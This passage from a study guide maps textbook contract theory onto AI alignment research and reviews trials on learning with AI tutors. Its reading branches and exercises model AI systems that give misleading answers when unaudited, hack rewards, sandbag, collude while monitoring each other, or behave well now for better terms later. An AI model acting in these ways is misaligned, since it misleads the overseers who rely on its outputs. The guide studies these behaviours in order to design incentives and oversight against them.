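Readers who get stuck can try an easier book, such as *An Introduction to the Economics of Information* by Macho-Stadler and Pérez-Castrillo (1997). It is the required text for Colombo's course, which lists Laffont and Martimort, Bolton and Dewatripont, and Salanié as further reading. Colombo also sets problems that don't count towards the grade, so that students can test themselves.

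### Branches by research question

After the core, most people need only one branch, which should take 20 to 25 hours.

**Reward design.** The reading is the rest of Holmström and Milgrom's article and chapter 8 of Bolton and Dewatripont, on supervision and collusion. The exercise that follows is to derive the equilibrium in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A solver model gains Ω by giving a misleading answer but loses D if that answer is audited. An auditor model gains c for catching a misleading answer, loses f for auditing a good one, and loses a on every audit. In equilibrium, the solver answers well with probability (c − a)/(c + f), and the auditor audits with probability Ω/D.

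With c = 10, f = 2 and a = 1, the solver answers well 75% of the time. If Ω is 1 and the penalty D is 4, the auditor checks a quarter of the answers. Doubling D to 8 halves the share of answers checked but doesn't change the solver's behaviour, as in the exercise on the lender and the entrepreneur. The equilibrium also isn't stable when both models learn gradually, so Agarwal and colleagues use a bandit algorithm to keep adjusting the rewards. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this reduced hallucinations on programming problems by up to 52%. A reader who knows bandits could try to reproduce the version of the game that uses two tiny neural networks.

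*Incentive-Responsive Agents* is a useful companion because it covers contracts for relationships that last weeks, in which the agent may care about keeping its memory and reputation.

A researcher studying elicitation can start with chapter 5 of Bolton and Dewatripont on disclosure, chapter 4 of Salanié on cheap talk, and chapters 5 and 8 of Börgers. The next readings are Gneiting and Raftery on scoring rules, *Decision Scoring Rules*, and the paper on sandbagging by Bergemann, Koh and Morris. Those working on debate would also benefit from Kamenica and Gentzkow.

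**Delegation and control rights.** The reading starts with chapters 11 and 12 of Bolton and Dewatripont, plus chapter 13 if the agent serves several principals. The second section of the 2012 article by Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues comes next. On delegation to companies that sell AI services, Malenfant points to work by Saig and colleagues on providers who may secretly substitute a cheaper model. The payment rules that Saig and colleagues derive correspond to composite hypothesis tests, which many machine learning researchers already know from statistics.

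**Robustness.** The reading starts with the rest of Carroll's article, followed by section 3 of Kambhampati and colleagues and chapter 10 of Börgers. The coding project is based on Yılmaz and colleagues, who consider a task with several steps and an agent whose model of the world differs from the principal's. The principal works backwards from the last step, using linear programs to find the smallest payments that get the agent to act as she wants. She learns which model the agent has by updating over a finite list of candidates, so leaving the agent's true model off the list would be an informative experiment.

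### Which chapters to read

In this table, essential chapters are part of the first pass or the core, and useful ones help with a particular research question or with revision.

| Chapters | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laffont and Martimort 1 | Skip | A history that later chapters don't depend on |
| Laffont and Martimort 2 | Essential | Two-type menus and the revelation principle |
| Laffont and Martimort 3 | Essential | More types, limited liability and audits |
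| Laffont and Martimort 4 | Essential | The clearest account of hidden action |
| Laffont and Martimort 5 | Essential | Several tasks, the basis of work on reward hacking |
| Laffont and Martimort 6 | Essential | Short practice with facts no court can verify |
| Laffont and Martimort 7 | Essential | Section 7.1 combines a false report with a hidden action |
| Laffont and Martimort 8 and 9 | Skip | Bolton and Dewatripont give repetition and hold-up more space |
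| Bolton and Dewatripont 1 and 2 | Skip | Overlap with Laffont and Martimort's early chapters |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 3 | Useful | How a costly action can reveal a type |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 4 | Essential | General methods for continuous effort and risk aversion |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 5 | Useful | Evidence that a model could withhold |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 6 and 7 | Skip | Stole and Börgers cover the relevant parts |
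| Bolton and Dewatripont 8 | Useful | AI systems that work together or monitor each other |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 9 and 10 | Useful | Agents that may behave well now to get better terms later |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 11 and 12 | Useful | Shutdown, oversight and permissions |
| Bolton and Dewatripont 13 | Useful | One agent with several principals |
| Salanié 2 and 5 | Useful | Quick revision, with exercises |
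| Salanié 4 | Useful | Cheap talk |
| Salanié 1, 3 and 6 to 8 | Skip | Brief treatments of topics covered elsewhere, and empirical work |
| Börgers 2 to 4 | Essential | Honest reporting by one agent and by several |
| Börgers 5 and 8 | Useful | General conditions for honesty, and rules without payments |
| Börgers 1, 6, 7 and 9 | Skip | An introduction, general versions of earlier results, and a specialised case |
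| Börgers 10 | Useful | Mechanisms for agents with unknown beliefs |
| Börgers 11 | Useful | Private information that changes over time |

The marks apply to alignment research. An economist would probably call Bolton and Dewatripont's chapter 7 essential and might leave out chapter 5.

### Four checks of fluency

One exercise is to **solve a contract in code** by writing a program that takes the cost of each action and the probability and value of each outcome, and returns the best payments. It should give the principal 3.5 in the three-action example from the section on hidden action. In the coding example, it should report that no payments make honest work the agent's best choice. Someone who has finished the first pass should manage this in an hour or two without looking at the formulas.

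**The researcher derives a two-type menu on paper.** In this exercise, each unit costs the supplier 1 or 3, with equal probability, and q units are worth 6q − q²/2 to the buyer. The researcher decides which constraints bind, solves for the menu and checks the remaining constraints. The buyer's best menu offers 7 for 5 units and 3 for 1 unit. The researcher then finds the share of low-cost suppliers at which the buyer stops dealing with high-cost ones, which is 60%.

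Wang and Huang's theorem on reward hacking is good practice for finding the assumption a theorem depends on, because its proof is short. Their second axiom allows the evaluation to compress the N qualities into K numbers in any way, but the proof uses something narrower. A useful exercise is to find where it does so before reading on.

A reader who looks only at the axioms will miss the narrower assumption, which is in the definition of the agent's weights. That definition assumes the evaluation measures K of the qualities one by one and ignores the rest. The single, correctly weighted score from the section on several tasks satisfies the axiom but not this definition.

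**Building a counterexample.** According to Wang and Huang's first corollary, if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, those with a higher distortion index (the agent's weight on a quality divided by the principal's) get more effort. Suppose the principal's weights on two qualities are 1 and 4, and the evaluation measures only the first, with weight 1. If the agent gives equal weight to the evaluation and the principal's aims, its weights are the averages, 1 and 2, and the indices are 1 and 0.5.

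If each quality is the square root of the effort put into it, an agent with 5 units of effort puts 1 unit into the first quality and 4 into the second. The quality with the lower index gets four times as much effort, so the corollary is false as stated. The proof wrongly treats the principal's weights as equal. The main theorem still holds in this example, because the principal would have wanted about 4.7 units for the second quality.

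Small cases are usually enough for studying a new theorem. A good routine is to try two agents, two actions or two qualities, with numbers that make one assumption fail while the others hold.

### How to study, with and without AI

Older research on learning supports starting with worked examples and then testing yourself. Sweller and Cooper (1985) found in experiments that students learned to solve algebra problems faster by studying worked solutions than by solving the same problems unaided. A 2013 review by Dunlosky and colleagues rated self-testing and spreading study over time as the most useful of ten common techniques. *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that students learn proofs by explaining to themselves why each step follows from the earlier ones.

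A reader could study one solved model line by line, close the book, and solve it again with different numbers. Solving it once more a week later gives a better idea of what they remember.

AI tutors can help, but the results depend heavily on how people use them. In Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks either. Anthropic reports that the largest gap was on debugging questions.

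Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings. The seven people who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the AI write all the code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the second, people practised fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then tried three more without it. The group that had practised with GPT-5 solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for the control group. Within the GPT-5 group, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. Nobody was paid for correct answers, so participants had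 less reason to learn than someone who has chosen to study a subject.

The closest trial to studying Börgers is by Chen and colleagues, in which 148 undergraduates learned to write proofs in discrete mathematics. Some got earlier access than others to an AI system with a chatbot and a tool that commented on students' drafts. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.7 points but made no detectable difference to exam scores. Students who used the chatbot more did worse on a later exam, even after the researchers controlled for earlier results. Use of the draft-review tool had no such association. Struggling students may have turned to the chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that it harmed them. But the chatbot was instructed not to give answers, and it complied in all 80 sessions the researchers checked, so withholding answers may not be enough to prevent harm.

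Other trials found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic and write an essay. Students who could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, though that difference just missed statistical significance. Students who had the AI write for them lost their advantage, while those who used it for explanations kept most of theirs.

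Contractor and Reyes also reviewed six experiments that randomly steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking themselves raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. These experiments provide stronger evidence than comparisons between people who chose how to use the tool.

In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 people took a test modelled on the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate school, before and after an hour of tutoring. People with AI tutors improved by about 6 percentage points more than a control group who watched unrelated videos, and their gains were statistically equivalent to those of people with human tutors. The final test came straight after the session, so the trial doesn't show how much people remembered later.

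The largest trial, reported in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, mostly in applied statistics, optimisation and similar subjects. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. Most of the tools required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, but the trial was too small to show which of the 33 types of tool helped.

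Similarly, an AI physics tutor tested at Harvard was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to KQED. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), college students learned more in less time with this tutor than in a class built around group problem-solving.

The trials together suggest a routine. The researcher works on an exercise alone for half an hour before asking an AI model for anything, then either asks for a hint or pastes in their own attempt and asks where it first goes wrong. After finishing the exercise, they ask for a new version with different numbers and solve it without help. Exercises completed with AI are a poor measure of progress. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people's results on logic puzzles with AI overestimated how well they later did alone.

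None of these trials studied researchers learning economic theory over several months. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) also found little evidence on whether what people learn with AI tutors lasts or carries over to new problems. Someone who wants to use contract theory in alignment research needs it to do both.

### What is worth learning when AI can solve the exercises

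Current AI models can solve the exercises in these textbooks and have settled much harder research questions, so a reader needs less skill at long calculations than a student did in 2005. For example, a reader can learn optimal control for a continuum of types in outline and leave the details to a model, along with most of the algebra between a first-order condition and its solution.

Learning to choose the right economic model is still worthwhile. A contract problem has a correct solution only after someone decides whether payments cost the principal anything, whether the agent can refuse, and whether the principal can keep a promise. Textbooks usually make these choices for firms and workers, and an AI assistant may apply them to a trained model without comment. Its advice could then be wrong even though its mathematics is right. For instance, it might tell a developer to limit a model's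 information rent even though the rewards she gives it are free.

Judging what a theorem means for a real system is also hard to delegate. A proof checker can confirm that the theorem follows from its axioms, but not that the axioms describe a language model.

It is less clear whether people can learn to make these judgements without doing the calculations themselves. Shen and Tamkin suspect that their control group did better at debugging because it ran into more errors and had to fix them. But the seven people who used AI only for conceptual questions and fixed their own errors did nearly as well as the control group. The sensible compromise is to solve the smallest version of each model by hand and use AI for the larger ones.

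Alignment researchers have another reason to keep some skill of their own. When they ask an AI model whether an oversight scheme is sound, they rely on the kind of system the scheme is supposed to oversee. This is safer if they can test the answer on a case with two types or two actions, which takes only a few minutes once they know the core material well.
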